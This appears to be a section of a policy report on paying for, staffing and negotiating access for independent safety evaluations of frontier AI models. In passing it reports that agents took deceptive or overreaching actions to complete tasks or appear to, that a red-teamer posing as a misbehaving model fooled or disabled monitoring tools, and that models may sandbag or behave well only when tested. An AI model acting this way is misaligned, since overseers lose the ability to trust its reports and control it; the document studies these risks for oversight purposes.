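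*FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) argues that announcements of AI breakthroughs in mathematics are hard to interpret because companies often leave out how many attempts they made and what they spent. Reports that a model lacks a dangerous capability need to include the same figures.

*EarlyEval* reduces token costs by predicting how an attempt will end and stopping it early, and it largely preserves the ranking of agents on three benchmarks. This is useful for a leaderboard but risky for a safety test, where a rare success late in a long attempt may be what the evaluator is looking for.

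### Staff, tasks and contracts

Staff usually cost more than computing. Six people working on an evaluation for four months, as Apollo's team will at OpenAI, would cost $600,000 in salaries, taxes and overheads, assuming $25,000 per person per month.

The assumed rate may be too low for this field. METR's founder, Elizabeth Barnes, explains in *ElizabethBarnes's quick takes* that METR has to compete with frontier developers for staff who can assess increasingly complex safety arguments. At $40,000 a month, the same team would cost $960,000. A small evaluation, with two people working for the 20 business days that AEF-1 treats as a common minimum, would cost about $50,000 at the lower rate.

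Part of that staff time goes into preparing tasks. Kapoor and colleagues found that setting up a single existing benchmark could take a person-week, or nearly $6,000 if staff time costs $25,000 a month. Their shared software cut this to hours. They still had to discard one agent's results because they discovered that test data had leaked into its setup only after they had paid for a significant number of runs.

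Grading can cost more than setting up the test. Adamczewski and Bloom describe another mathematics project, First Proof, in which 30 experts reviewed 39 AI-written proofs, two or three to a proof, for a total of 78 to 117 reviews. If each review took ten hours at $100 an hour, grading would cost between $78,000 and $117,000, and the organisers would have to pay again for every new system. FrontierMath Erdős avoids this expense by requiring proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check each step. Few safety questions allow such a cheap and reliable check.

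Evaluators also spend time protecting confidential information. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality, from public information to material that only certain staff may see. Someone has to classify the information, control access and maintain the systems that enforce the rules. An embedded evaluator can avoid some of this expense by using the developer's equipment, as Transluce will at OpenAI. Legal work is hard to avoid while every contract is different, and standard contracts would help small evaluators most. Sixty hours of a lawyer's time at an assumed $600 an hour would cost $36,000, a small share of the cost of a four-month project but a large one for a team that has a model for a week.

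Laboratory uplift trials, which compare volunteers who do practical biology with and without a model's help, have further costs and no standard price. Paying 100 volunteers $30 an hour for 40 hours each would cost $120,000. The organisers would also need laboratory space, materials, supervisors and ethical review, plus more volunteers to detect a small effect.

### The rising price of a human baseline

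A human baseline measures how often people succeed at the same task as the model, or how long they take, and helps readers interpret the model's score. If three people each spend 16 hours on a task at $100 an hour, the baseline costs $4,800. For a 128-hour task, it costs $38,400. As models learn to handle longer tasks, evaluators need longer tasks to find their limits, and the cost of timing people rises in proportion.

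The table shows how this affects the cost of a whole evaluation. It combines the staff and computing costs from the examples above with the cost of baselines for ten tasks.

| Cost | Assumption | With ten 16-hour tasks | With ten 128-hour tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff, including task writing | Six people for four months at $25,000 a month each | $600,000 | $600,000 |
| Model computing | 59 attempts of 100 million tokens at $15 per million | $88,500 | $88,500 |
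| Human baseline | Three people per task at $100 an hour | $48,000 | $384,000 |
| Legal work | 60 hours at $600 an hour | $36,000 | $36,000 |
| Secure workspace | The developer provides it | $0 | $0 |
| Total | | $772,500 | $1,108,500 |

The baseline's share of the total rises from 6 per cent to 35 per cent. This is probably an underestimate, because the evaluator must also pay people who give up partway. Specialists in fields such as network security may charge more than $100 an hour. A 128-hour task also takes 16 working days, so an evaluator with only a few weeks' access to a model would have to time people before the model arrived.

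Existing grants for baselines are small by comparison. Good Ventures' *Epoch AI — FrontierMath Benchmark Improvements* (2025) records a $70,000 grant to Epoch, partly for a tournament in which mathematicians would attempt some of the problems in FrontierMath, an earlier Epoch benchmark. At $100 an hour, the full grant would pay for three people to each attempt fourteen 16-hour tasks, but only one 128-hour task.

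### Whether the payer affects the findings

Each evaluation costs several hundred thousand dollars or more, and the developer is the obvious payer because it has the money and creates the risk. Companies also pay for their own financial audits, and some of those audits have failed notoriously. Arthur Andersen audited the American energy company Enron while earning millions in consulting fees from it. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, say that Andersen ignored signs of fraud to avoid upsetting a valuable client. EY approved the accounts of the German payments company Wirecard for years before Wirecard admitted in 2020 that €1.9 billion of its reported cash probably did not exist.

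These cases show that an audit can fail badly when the client pays, but they don't prove that payment caused the failure. Most large companies pay their own auditors, and most of those companies are not frauds. An auditor may also miss a fraud because the client deceived it or its work was poor. To isolate the effect of who pays, researchers need to compare similar audits paid for by different parties.

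*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites a study by Strobl and Xia of two credit rating agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by those companies and the other by investors. The agencies' ratings differed more when the company-paid agency appeared to have more business at stake. This points to a conflict of interest, although the agencies may have differed in other ways.

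Duflo and colleagues' own study is stronger evidence because it was a randomised trial. It took place in Gujarat, an industrial Indian state that has required highly polluting plants to hire an outside auditor every year since 1996. The auditors measured air and water pollution on three visits a year and reported to the state regulator. On paper, the system had strict safeguards. Audit teams had to renew their certification every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and auditors could lose their certification for filing inaccurate reports.

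However, the plants chose their auditors and negotiated the price. The plants reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees per audit, while Duflo and colleagues estimate that a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type in the study, cost about 40,000. At the lower price, some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements they reported.

The trial covered 473 plants and ran for two years, beginning in 2009. Duflo and colleagues, working with the regulator, randomly chose about half the plants for a new system with four changes:

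- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a modest profit.
- Technicians from independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20 per cent of the measurements, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
- In the second year, the fee depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

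Under the old system, 29 per cent of audits falsely reported pollution below the legal limit. The new system reduced false reports by 23 percentage points, or about 80 per cent. For particulates, *Unique study reduces pollution in India* (2013) reports that 59 per cent of plants broke the limit while standard audits caught only 7 per cent. Audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time reported more truthfully under the new one. This suggests that the change in incentives, rather than a change in which firms did the work, improved the reports.

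Average pollution from the plants also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, which J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* reports as 28 per cent. The dirtiest plants made most of the reductions, probably because the regulator saved its harshest penalties for them.

The trial doesn't show that a central fund would be enough by itself, because Duflo and colleagues introduced it together with random assignment, higher fees and repeat measurements, and can't separate the effects. They have non-experimental evidence that paying auditors for accuracy improved reports further. They also argue that each change needs the others. Without repeat measurements, a plant could bribe its auditor. If plants still chose their auditors, those known to be lenient would still win business. If the fee were too low, even an honest auditor couldn't afford to take the measurements.

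Pollution auditors measure the same substances with standard equipment, so a second team can easily repeat the work, but AI evaluators often design their own tests, and two good teams may reasonably reach different results. Gujarat also had 42 audit firms doing similar work in the first year of the trial. The few dozen organisations that evaluate frontier models have different specialisms, so random assignment among them could send biologists to investigate deception. A fund would need to assign evaluators at random within each specialism, and some specialisms have only one or two evaluators.

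Gujarat's later reform supports the case for having developers bear the cost. In 2015, the regulator introduced software that assigns auditors at random across the state. According to J-PAL, plants still pay for their audits, but at a fixed price. Polluters can therefore fund the system as long as they cannot choose the auditor or bargain over the fee.

### Who could pay

Today's arrangements for frontier models mostly lack that protection. Anthropic pays Accenture directly to work as an embedded evaluator. CNBC reports that Anthropic justified this by saying the work was important and urgent, but said funding should come from pooled or government sources in the long term. Direct payment is quick and puts the cost on the company that creates the risk. But it also leaves Accenture in much the same position as Gujarat's auditors under the old system, because Anthropic chose it and can decide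 whether to rehire it.

METR takes no payment for its risk assessments and Transluce takes none for its OpenAI pilot, but both let developers cover the computing costs. For the intrusion test above, those costs would be $88,500 at list prices.

Free computing is easier to defend than a fee. It can't be used to pay salaries, and if METR bought the tokens instead, its donors' money would go to the company under evaluation. But METR uses free tokens for its general research and engineering as well as for evaluations, so a developer that withdrew them could slow work unrelated to that developer's models. It would be safer for the developer to provide a fixed amount of computing for each agreed evaluation and let the evaluator use all of it, whatever the early results showed. Even an evaluator that refuses money still depends on the developer for access to the next model.

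Philanthropy can pay for work that no developer would buy, and a donor usually has no reason to want a particular company to pass. Koivula and Tlaie consider philanthropy too unpredictable and small to support the whole field. Bak-Coleman points out that donors may also have financial interests in AI. An evaluator that relies on donations should publicly name its donors and state each one's share of its funding.

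A government can pay evaluators with tax money, which no developer can threaten to take away, but the funding lasts only as long as ministers support it. Brundage and colleagues report that the UK's AI Security Institute has £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff. Governments can also hire outside evaluators. METR earns a small part of its income from a contract to advise the EU's AI Office on assessing the risk that people lose control of AI systems.

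Insurers have a commercial reason to want accurate results. If an evaluator understates a risk, the insurer charges too little and may have to pay the claim. Brundage and colleagues therefore see insurers as natural customers for audits. But an insurer can lose no more than its policy limit, so it has less reason to pay for evidence about disasters far beyond that limit. It also has little reason to investigate a harm that its policy excludes or that nobody could sue over. Koivula and Tlaie add that AI risks could be global, which makes them harder to insure than car accidents, and that strong liability laws would have to come first. Insurance seems better suited to paying for checks on common, measurable losses than on catastrophic ones.

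Brundage and colleagues also suggest that large customers in sectors such as health care could pay. These customers would want to know whether a product was reliable, but each would have reason to wait for another to buy the audit and then read the results. They would also have little interest in models that a developer uses only internally.

### A common fund on the German model

Under Koivula and Tlaie's proposal, developers would have to pay for testing but could not choose who tests their models. The proposal is based on Germany's TÜV, a group of organisations that inspect products such as cars and medical devices. After a steam boiler exploded at a German brewery in 1865, killing one person, more than 20 business owners formed an association to inspect and insure boilers. This association became the first TÜV.

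Under the proposal, leading AI companies would each contribute 0.05 per cent of their capital spending on general-purpose AI to a common fund. Koivula and Tlaie estimated in July 2025 that this would come to roughly $10 million to $50 million per company, based on capital spending of $19 billion to $100 billion. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, would help start the fund, and philanthropists could add to it. An independent nonprofit would run it, with advice from industry and civil society. The fund would select and pay the evaluators and move them to different companies after a set period. Evaluators would have a protected way to report interference.

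The sums look adequate, since at $772,500 each, $10 million would pay for about a dozen evaluations like the one in the table, and $50 million for more than sixty. The formula needs more work, because a developer that rents its computing power from a cloud provider may have little capital spending of its own. The fund would have to count rent too or charge the provider. Voluntary contributions are also unreliable, because a company could stop paying after a harsh report. Governments would probably have to make payment compulsory for the fund to last.

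The proposal would give evaluators two of the protections in the Gujarat trial, since the developer would no longer choose them or pay them directly. Its plans for accreditation and rotation are less reassuring, because Gujarat already had certified auditors and a three-year limit when 29 per cent of audits contained false reports of compliance. The trial also had an outside team repeat a random sample of the auditors' work. Koivula and Tlaie don't propose this, though they call for evaluators to follow the "four-eyes principle", under which a second person checks the work.

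Such checks would be affordable. For the intrusion test, a second team could repeat 12 of the 59 attempts for $18,000 in computing. Repeating this few attempts would mainly catch serious errors. If the first evaluator reported no successes but the model's true success rate were 30 per cent, the second team would have a 99 per cent chance of seeing at least one success. If the true rate were 5 per cent, that chance would be 46 per cent. A single success on a repeat wouldn't prove that the first report was dishonest, because models are inconsistent. GPT-6 Astra, for example, solved one of the Erdős problems in two of four attempts. The second team would need to read the records of the original attempts as well as run new ones, and the fund should pay for both before the first evaluator starts work.

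## Whether evaluation capacity can keep up with the industry

A fund for evaluations is of little use without people to carry them out. Evaluators raised far more money in 2026 than before, but most are still small, and they may take longer to hire and train staff than donors took to fund them.

### Staff and money

METR is the clearest example. According to METR's *Updates*, a list of its publications, it raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to 14 August 2026. CNBC compares this with the $13.6 million in contributions that METR's tax filing shows for all of 2024. The comparison overstates the growth if donors will pay their commitments over several years. Spread over three years, $71 million is about $24 million a year, or 1.7 times the 2024 figure rather than five times. That is still much more than METR sought in its *November 2025 progress report* (2025), which was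 about $5 million for each of three main lines of work in 2026.

METR has fewer than 50 full-time staff, CNBC reports. Its website lists 25 technical and seven operations staff, plus leadership and policy staff. The UK's AI Security Institute is larger, with more than 100 technical staff. Vals AI grew from eight employees to roughly 30 during 2026 and announced a $40 million funding round in August, according to its chief executive. But it specialises in benchmarks for particular industries, so its growth adds little capacity to investigate questions such as whether a model would sabotage its developer.

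These three organisations have about 180 people between them. If another 30 organisations average ten people each, the whole field has fewer than 500, including managers and people who build benchmarks. The average of ten is a guess, but the comparisons below would change only if the true total were several times larger.

Accenture could add substantial evaluation capacity. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says both companies expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for embedded evaluation. Accenture describes the same money more broadly, as investment "in AI safety", which could include research or products unrelated to checking Anthropic. At the previous section's assumed rate of $25,000 per person per month, $200 million a year would pay for more than 650 people. Accenture has about 799,000 employees and could assemble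 a team of that size, though few of them have tested a frontier model. The sum is also only an expectation, and Accenture's announcement includes the usual warning that such statements are not guarantees.

### How many evaluators the industry needs

A simple formula gives a first estimate of demand:

> Full-time staff = developers × major releases a year × person-months per assessment × risk areas ÷ 12

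Apollo's six people will spend four months at OpenAI, which is 24 person-months of work. If it takes that much work to answer one question about a release, such as whether the model can break into company networks, and six developers each make four major releases a year, then answering that question for every release would take 6 × 4 × 24 = 576 person-months a year, or 48 full-time staff. Answering five such questions for every release would take 240 full-time staff.

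All four inputs are uncertain. The table changes one at a time and keeps the others at the values above, with five risk areas.

| Assumption | Range | Staff needed |
|---|---|---|
| Developers | 4 to 8 | 160 to 320 |
| Major releases per developer a year | 2 to 8 | 120 to 480 |
| Risk areas | 1 to 5 | 48 to 240 |
| Person-months per assessment | 2 to 24 | 20 to 240 |

Whether there are enough evaluators depends most on how long each assessment takes. The low estimate is two people working for 20 business days, the period AEF-1 treats as a common minimum, and METR could then staff the whole programme by itself. At 24 person-months per assessment, the programme would occupy about half the people in the field. So there are probably enough evaluators to check every major release briefly (roughly assurance level AAL-1), but not to do the months of work that AAL-2 requires.

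The estimate of 240 people is low for two reasons. First, it assumes that evaluators only do assessments, but they also write new tasks, build software and do research. If these take half their time, the field needs 480 people. Second, it spreads the work evenly over the year. If a developer allows four weeks before release, a single question would need 24 people at once, almost as many as METR's 25 named technical staff. Two developers may also release models in the same month.

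If six developers each made four releases a year, and each release were assessed on five questions, evaluators would need to complete 120 assessments a year. Actual output is far below this level. From January to 5 November 2026, METR, the best-funded nonprofit, listed eight reviews, pre-release tests and red-teaming exercises on its updates page, six at Anthropic and two at OpenAI. Other evaluators were also active, and METR published broader work, including its risk report on four companies, but its work is still concentrated on two developers.

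### What evaluators have to keep pace with

Developers' spending matters to evaluators mainly because larger models are expensive to run. The cost of benchmarking the best available model has been at least tripling each year, so even tripling an evaluator's computing budget might only maintain the amount of testing. METR's $71 million is less than 0.4 per cent of $19 billion, the lowest annual capital spending that Koivula and Tlaie estimated for a leading AI company in 2025, but a data centre that costs twice as much doesn't need twice as many evaluators.

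When releases are frequent, a company may have a newer model by the time a review is published. METR published its review of one section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report on 8 May. Its reviews of two sections of the August report followed on 20 October and 5 November, after METR had published a summary of its tests on a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5. These reviews usually describe a company's position two or three months before publication. Part of the delay comes from the two sides exchanging questions and agreeing what is confidential, so a shortage of staff doesn't explain all of it.

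Evaluators may find it hardest to keep up with longer tasks. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) found that AI agents can complete software projects that would take human experts days or weeks, when progress is easy to verify. METR has also begun to study what work would be like with models that can handle 200-hour tasks. Human baselines for ten tasks of that length, with three people per task, would take 6,000 hours, or about 36 person-months. That is more than the 24 person-months in the estimate above, and it does not include testing the model.

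Some long tasks can be graded without this expense. In MirrorCode, a benchmark by METR and Epoch AI, agents have to recreate a complex program without seeing its source code. The evaluator can run both programs and compare their behaviour instead of grading the work by hand. METR found agents much weaker at strategic judgement, stealth and anticipating an adversary, and nobody has an equally cheap way to check those skills.

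### Which shortage matters most

Money was METR's main constraint until recently, but it probably isn't now. The funding committed to METR would pay for almost 240 people for a year at $25,000 a month each, which is the full number in the estimate for five questions, or about 150 people at $40,000 a month. METR employs fewer than 50. Smaller groups may still be short of money, and a good year of donations doesn't give the field the "viable business model" that Venkatasubramanian of Brown University told CNBC it needs.

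Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs thinks there are too few evaluators. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," he told Global Security Mag about METR's team at Anthropic. Anthropic had compared the arrangement to bank supervision, but Krell replied that large banks have teams of resident examiners, rotating staff and processes that have been examined for decades. He said he would judge the arrangement by whether the number of evaluators grew with the capability of the models. The estimate above supports his view. At 24 person-months per assessment, examining five questions for each of four releases a year would take 40 full-time evaluators at each developer.

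John Strand of Black Hills Information Security, quoted in the same article, called the arrangement exactly the kind of oversight people had been asking for. He and Krell disagree less than it seems, because a small team can find a serious fault even if it can't check everything. In March 2026, METR reported that one staff member spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities. In October, one person from METR and one from Redwood Research did the same at OpenAI in three weeks, with similar results. But if these teams had found nothing, three weeks would have been a poor basis for calling the systems secure. Readers can take a fault reported by the six researchers at Anthropic at face value, but how far they can rely on a clean result depends on how much the researchers examined.

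More staff would do little to help an evaluator who cannot see the evidence or cannot publish it. METR says its access for a risk report on four developers allowed it to put limits on the risk without the caveats its earlier projects had needed. Even a cooperative company can restrict what an evaluator publishes. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic let METR state its main conclusions about risk but redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so another evaluator would struggle to check the reasoning or build on it.

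Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, argues that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Hugging Face has an interest in the question, since Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists it among the organisations Anthropic is in early discussions with.

The answer therefore depends on the developer. Skilled people are now the scarcest resource at Anthropic, and perhaps at OpenAI, where a small number of evaluators have agreed access. At other developers, access is the main constraint. Computing is a lesser problem for an evaluator such as METR that gets free tokens from developers, though a university group without them could not afford many long tests. For biological and some cyber risks, specialists with security clearance are scarce, and a government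 can't quickly fix that by spending more.

Deeper access also makes evaluators a target. METR (2026) disclosed two security incidents. In March, attackers stole a key that let them run public models at METR's expense, and later someone systematically probed its public-facing systems. METR believes neither incident exposed sensitive information. A group that holds several developers' secrets needs security staff, and hiring them leaves fewer positions for evaluators.

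### Doing more with the same people

University researchers are the most obvious source of new evaluators. Brundage and colleagues propose an accreditation programme with tiered certificates and endorsements for particular specialisms. A statistician could then qualify to check the design and scoring of a test without learning how to investigate a company's security. Tiers would bring people in faster than a single demanding qualification. But newcomers would still need experience testing frontier models, which they can get only if developers let them join experienced teams. Brundage and colleagues also propose an "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw accreditation, modelled on the body that oversees the auditors of listed companies in the United States.

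Consortia let members use each other's specialists instead of hiring their own, but they don't add anyone to the field, and the members have to agree on methods, confidentiality and the wording of the report.

Governments could save more by accepting each other's results. If three jurisdictions each required a full assessment of the same releases, they would need 144 staff for one question instead of 48. If one did the full assessment and the other two each repeated a fifth of it, the total would be about 67. The British and American institutes have already agreed to work together and have begun joint testing. But a mistake in the design of the first assessment could pass into all three, so the other two jurisdictions should choose which parts to repeat and write some tests of their own.

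Evaluators can also stop treating every release alike. The AI Security Institute described a pilot system with three tiers of testing:

- Light, automated tests take a few days, or one to two weeks with quality checks and reporting.
- Standard tests add manual work, such as new methods of attack, and take one to two weeks.
- Elevated tests include full red-teaming by experts, sometimes with studies of human volunteers, and can take several weeks.

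A worrying or surprising result at one tier triggers testing at the next. If all 120 assessments in the estimate began with one person-month of light testing, and a quarter went on to the full 24 person-months, the programme would need 70 staff instead of 240.

The saving depends on the light tests catching the dangerous cases. The institute warns that light tests may produce false negatives, and says that how far results at one tier can substitute for those at a higher tier is a key open question. Evaluators could measure how often the light tests miss dangerous cases by giving the full assessment to a random tenth of the cases that pass. This would require nine more full assessments and 18 more staff, bringing the total to 88 staff. The extra assessments are worth including because the failure rate of the light tests would otherwise remain unknown.

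METR also considers periodic assessments of a whole company much more promising for risks from misalignment than assessing each model at its public release. Periodic assessments would also cover models that a company uses only internally. Doing two a year instead of four would halve the estimate to 120 staff. But a new product can create a risk of misuse by the public on the day it goes on sale. Brundage and colleagues suggest combining periodic reviews of things that change slowly, such as governance, with extra reviews after major releases or incidents and continuous automated monitoring of the product.

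### AI systems that run and grade the tests

Automation could reduce the time each assessment takes, which is the largest number in the estimate. A program first launches hundreds of attempts in parallel and records each one. The AI Security Institute has released a framework for this, Inspect, and METR has released a platform, Hawk, which at least one government unit uses. A second AI model can play the user, vary the scenario and press harder when the model under test begins to give in. A third model grades each answer against a rubric, a specialist's list of what a correct or dangerous answer contains. Another can read the full transcripts for signs of cheating or deliberate underperformance. Human evaluators then examine the cases the software flags.

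Automation suits some parts of an audit better than others. Agents do well at engineering tasks with a clear measure of success, which make up much of setting up a benchmark. Interviewing employees and judging a company's safety argument are closer to the strategic work at which METR found agents weak. If half of each 24-person-month assessment were engineering and grading, and automation removed 80 per cent of that half, the assessment would still take 14.4 person-months, and five questions would need 144 staff.

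Some evidence suggests that automated grading and review are effective. The AI Security Institute calibrates its automated graders against scores from human experts. It still advises against making strong claims based on automated tests alone, partly because they don't resemble real use. In METR's *Progress Report* (2025), an AI review of GPT-5's reasoning detected many cases of cheating and helped METR conclude that the model was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose. These cases show that the reviewer can catch cheating, but not how much it missed.

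In METR's three-week exercise at Anthropic, a researcher playing a misbehaving model disabled or fooled similar monitoring tools with modest effort. METR believes the monitors would have caught the attempt almost immediately if they could also have read the researcher's notes and brainstorming. An AI reviewer is therefore much more reliable when it can see the model's reasoning, which an evaluator with black-box access cannot show it.

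An evaluator can estimate how many failures a grader misses by having people reread a random sample of the transcripts it passed. If they find no missed failures in 299 transcripts, they can be 95 per cent confident that the grader wrongly passed fewer than 1 per cent. At 15 minutes per transcript, rereading the sample takes about 75 hours, compared with 2,500 hours for 10,000 transcripts. But almost 100 of those 10,000 could still be wrongly passed, and a rare, serious failure could be among them. The evaluator should therefore also plant transcripts that contain known failures of the most serious kind and count how many the grader catches.

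The best available grader may be a model made by the company under audit. It may share blind spots with the model under test, because the company trained both on similar data with similar methods. The developer may also be able to change the grader without notice, or to see the evaluator's prompts and learn what the test measures. If the audit is meant to determine whether the company's models deceive people, using one of them as the grader assumes that it is honest. METR found that agents faced with hard tasks routinely took deceptive or overreaching actions to complete them or to appear to have done so. A model given the hard task of grading thousands of long transcripts might do the same.

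Another company's model avoids some of these problems, but that company competes with the developer under audit, and the developer may refuse to let confidential transcripts leave its systems. An evaluator can instead run a model with published weights on its own computers, where nobody else can alter it, but such a model may be too weak to follow what a stronger one is doing. The most practical course is to use the developer's model for work that a program or a person can check, such as writing test software or finding passages to read. For judgements about honesty, the evaluator should use at least one grader from another source and have people settle disagreements between graders.

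## Agreeing access and the right to publish

An evaluator can grade a developer's confidential transcripts only if the developer agrees to share them. The contract determines what the evaluator sees, how long it has access and what it may publish. The two should settle these terms before work starts, because a developer that has seen an unwelcome result has little reason to grant more access or publishing rights. For each term it requests, the evaluator can ask which conclusion it would have to drop if the developer refused.

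### What each kind of access adds

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides access into three parts: the model, information about it, and time.

The evaluator and developer first need to agree on which version of the model to test. OpenAI has supported outside tests of early checkpoints since GPT-4, but an early checkpoint may differ from the released product. To test capability with the safeguards off, an evaluator also needs a "helpful-only" version, which the developer hasn't trained to refuse, and a way to switch off the filters on prompts and answers. Without these, the evaluator can't claim that the model lacks a capability. The tested version should stay available after the developer replaces it, or nobody else can repeat the tests.

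The raw chain of thought helps an evaluator tell whether a low score reflects inability, refusal or deliberate underperformance. Without it, a low score is weaker evidence that the model is harmless.

Access to the model's internals lets an evaluator measure rare behaviour. Suppose a model gives one particular dangerous answer once in 10,000 attempts. An evaluator who sees only outputs needs about 30,000 attempts for a 95 per cent chance of seeing it at least once. If the developer reveals the probability the model gives to each token, the evaluator can multiply the probabilities along the answer to calculate how likely it is. This works only for one exact wording, so the evaluator still has to sample other answers.

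Fine-tuning (further training, here on the evaluator's own data) can bring out capabilities that safety training has hidden. An evaluator who can't fine-tune the model can't say much about what it would do for a thief who stole the weights or a customer allowed to retrain it.

Apollo's tests for deception show why full white-box access matters. Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed low rates of deception, but Apollo was concerned that the model may have recognised it was being tested. A model that is honest and one that behaves well only for a test can produce identical outputs, so an evaluator who sees only outputs has less evidence about why a model behaved well. With access to activations, an evaluator can train a probe, a small program that looks for internal patterns associated with lying or honesty. Probes can be wrong, so evaluators have to check them on cases where they know the answer. Evaluators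 can also alter the activations and see whether the behaviour changes. Charnock and colleagues cite research in which white-box attacks exposed dangerous behaviour that testing inputs and outputs had missed.

Information about the training data helps an evaluator explain why a model does badly on a subject. If a model does badly on virology questions, its developer may have removed virology from the training data, or the model may be deliberately scoring below its ability. A list of excluded topics gives the evaluator a rough indication of which explanation is right. An estimate of how much hazardous material got past the filters is more useful, and permission to search the data is better still.

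Apollo's four claims about subversion, listed in the opening section, show why an evaluator also needs training records and logs of the developer's own use of its models. Without them, the evaluator can't determine what training rewarded or how models behaved inside the company. Interviews with staff help it find out which logs exist and whether employees follow the company's written rules.

Evaluators with one to three weeks can usually find only obvious vulnerabilities, according to Charnock and colleagues, because they lack time to build new tests or rerun failed ones. Outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.5 had one week, so a clean result from them was weak evidence of safety. With longer evaluations, however, the model may change before release, so the contract should let the evaluator repeat its most important tests on the final version.

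Investigators also need time. Three researchers from METR and Redwood had a total of six days on site to investigate the Hugging Face attack, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they said had "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers".

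Even with a long schedule, a low limit on computing can prevent an evaluator from running enough tests. The 59 intrusion attempts in the opening section's example would use 100 million tokens each, or 5.9 billion in total. If the contract allowed 100 million tokens a day, the evaluator could make only 20 attempts in 20 business days, too few to support the claim.

### Access levels and the AEF-1 standard

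The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice commits developers that sign it to giving evaluators "appropriate" access, but doesn't spell out what that means. Such access may follow best practice, the state of the art or more innovative processes, and Charnock and colleagues match an access level (AL) to each. These levels describe what the evaluator receives, whereas the assurance levels (AALs) in the opening section describe how much confidence the evaluator's conclusions deserve.

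| Level | Access to the model | Information | Standard in the Code | When it might suit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box: prompts and outputs | Minimal, such as excluded training topics and a list of safeguards | Best practice | A minor update, or a model that poses little systemic risk |
| AL2 | Grey-box: token probabilities, some activations, fine-tuning on the evaluator's data | Substantial, such as internal test methods and how well filters perform | State of the art | A release with a significant jump in capability |
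| AL3 | White-box: full access to activations, more control over fine-tuning, direct access to filters | Comprehensive, such as full internal test reports and a breakdown of training data | More innovative | A step change in capability, or a release that depends on the result |

The matching is Charnock and colleagues' own interpretation, and they expect the standards to change. The same label can also cover different items in different papers. Charnock and colleagues list raw reasoning under black-box access (AL1) and treat the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model) as minimal information. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, use the same three levels but put both items at AL2. An evaluator promised AL1 access could expect raw reasoning under one paper but not the other, so a contract should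 list each item by name.

AEF-1 requires "sufficient technical access to assess the specific system characteristics being evaluated", so the access an evaluator needs depends on the question under study. An evaluator who checks how often a chatbot gives bad medical advice may need only its outputs, while one who investigates hidden aims needs far more. Charnock and colleagues object that the standard doesn't say concretely when each kind of access is necessary, so a developer and an evaluator could both cite it and still disagree about what access to grant.

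AEF-1 is more immediately useful for disclosure. Transluce will use it to document the conditions of its OpenAI pilot, which will help readers compare them with those of other evaluations. A shared standard should also shorten negotiations.

### Why developers limit access

Evaluators often need evidence that is a trade secret. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports this as a key sticking point. A person familiar with past negotiations told Reuters that information AI companies consider crucial intellectual property can also be relevant to a model's risks, which leads to disputes and redactions. For example, a record of how a developer rewarded its model could help an evaluator find the cause of bad behaviour, but it could also help a competitor copy the training method.

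Developers also worry about security. An evaluator who fine-tunes a model and studies its filters learns how to defeat them, and if those methods leaked, attackers could use them. Even token probabilities can reveal details of a model's architecture. In an extreme case, a malicious evaluator could use a helpful-only model to plan a cyberattack.

Another concern is that evaluators may also work for a developer's rivals. METR now has agreements with both Anthropic and OpenAI. Clubic reports that Anthropic withholds its models' architecture for this reason, although it generally tries to share details, after internal approval, when the stakes justify it. A researcher who has seen one developer's solution to a problem may unintentionally pass it on when advising another.

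Hurel and colleagues, writing for the British defence think tank RUSI, propose an Access–Risk Matrix that would let the two sides discuss these concerns one at a time. It sets six types of access, from simple queries to computing infrastructure, against seven risks:

- model theft;
- capability reconstruction;
- model manipulation;
- safety bypass;
- accidental exposure;
- compromised credentials;
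- persistent access.

The matrix gives an indicative severity rating for each combination. The paper proposes technical, procedural and contractual controls and assigns each to the developer, the evaluator or both.

If an evaluator asks for activations and the developer objects that someone could steal the model, the developer could keep the weights on its own servers and provide an interface that returns activations, with expiring accounts and a log of every query. If it still refused, it would have to explain which risk remained. The two sides can't use the matrix to decide whether the evaluator needs the activations, because Hurel and colleagues don't try to define sufficient access. Their work drew on 39 experts, including some from frontier developers, and had Google's support, so evaluators may want to check its severity ratings against their own.

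Some of these controls are already in use. In the summer's three-week exercise at OpenAI, the researchers from METR and Redwood worked under escort, on OpenAI devices that never left the premises. At Anthropic, METR's embedded team does not share its work with METR colleagues on other Anthropic projects. METR also tests and audits its own security at least once a year. With precautions like these, a developer would struggle to justify a blanket refusal on security grounds. The problem of rivals is harder to solve, because researchers will remember what they have seen even if their devices are controlled.

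### Redaction, advance sight and disputes

A redacted report can still be informative if the evaluator can say whether the redactions affect its conclusions. After METR tested GPT-5, Lucas Sato listed what METR had redacted: details of an "assurance checklist", some longer extracts of the model's reasoning, and context about an interim report to OpenAI. He said none of this affected METR's conclusions. In its risk report on four developers, METR similarly said that it had redacted nothing important to its conclusions, except where noted.

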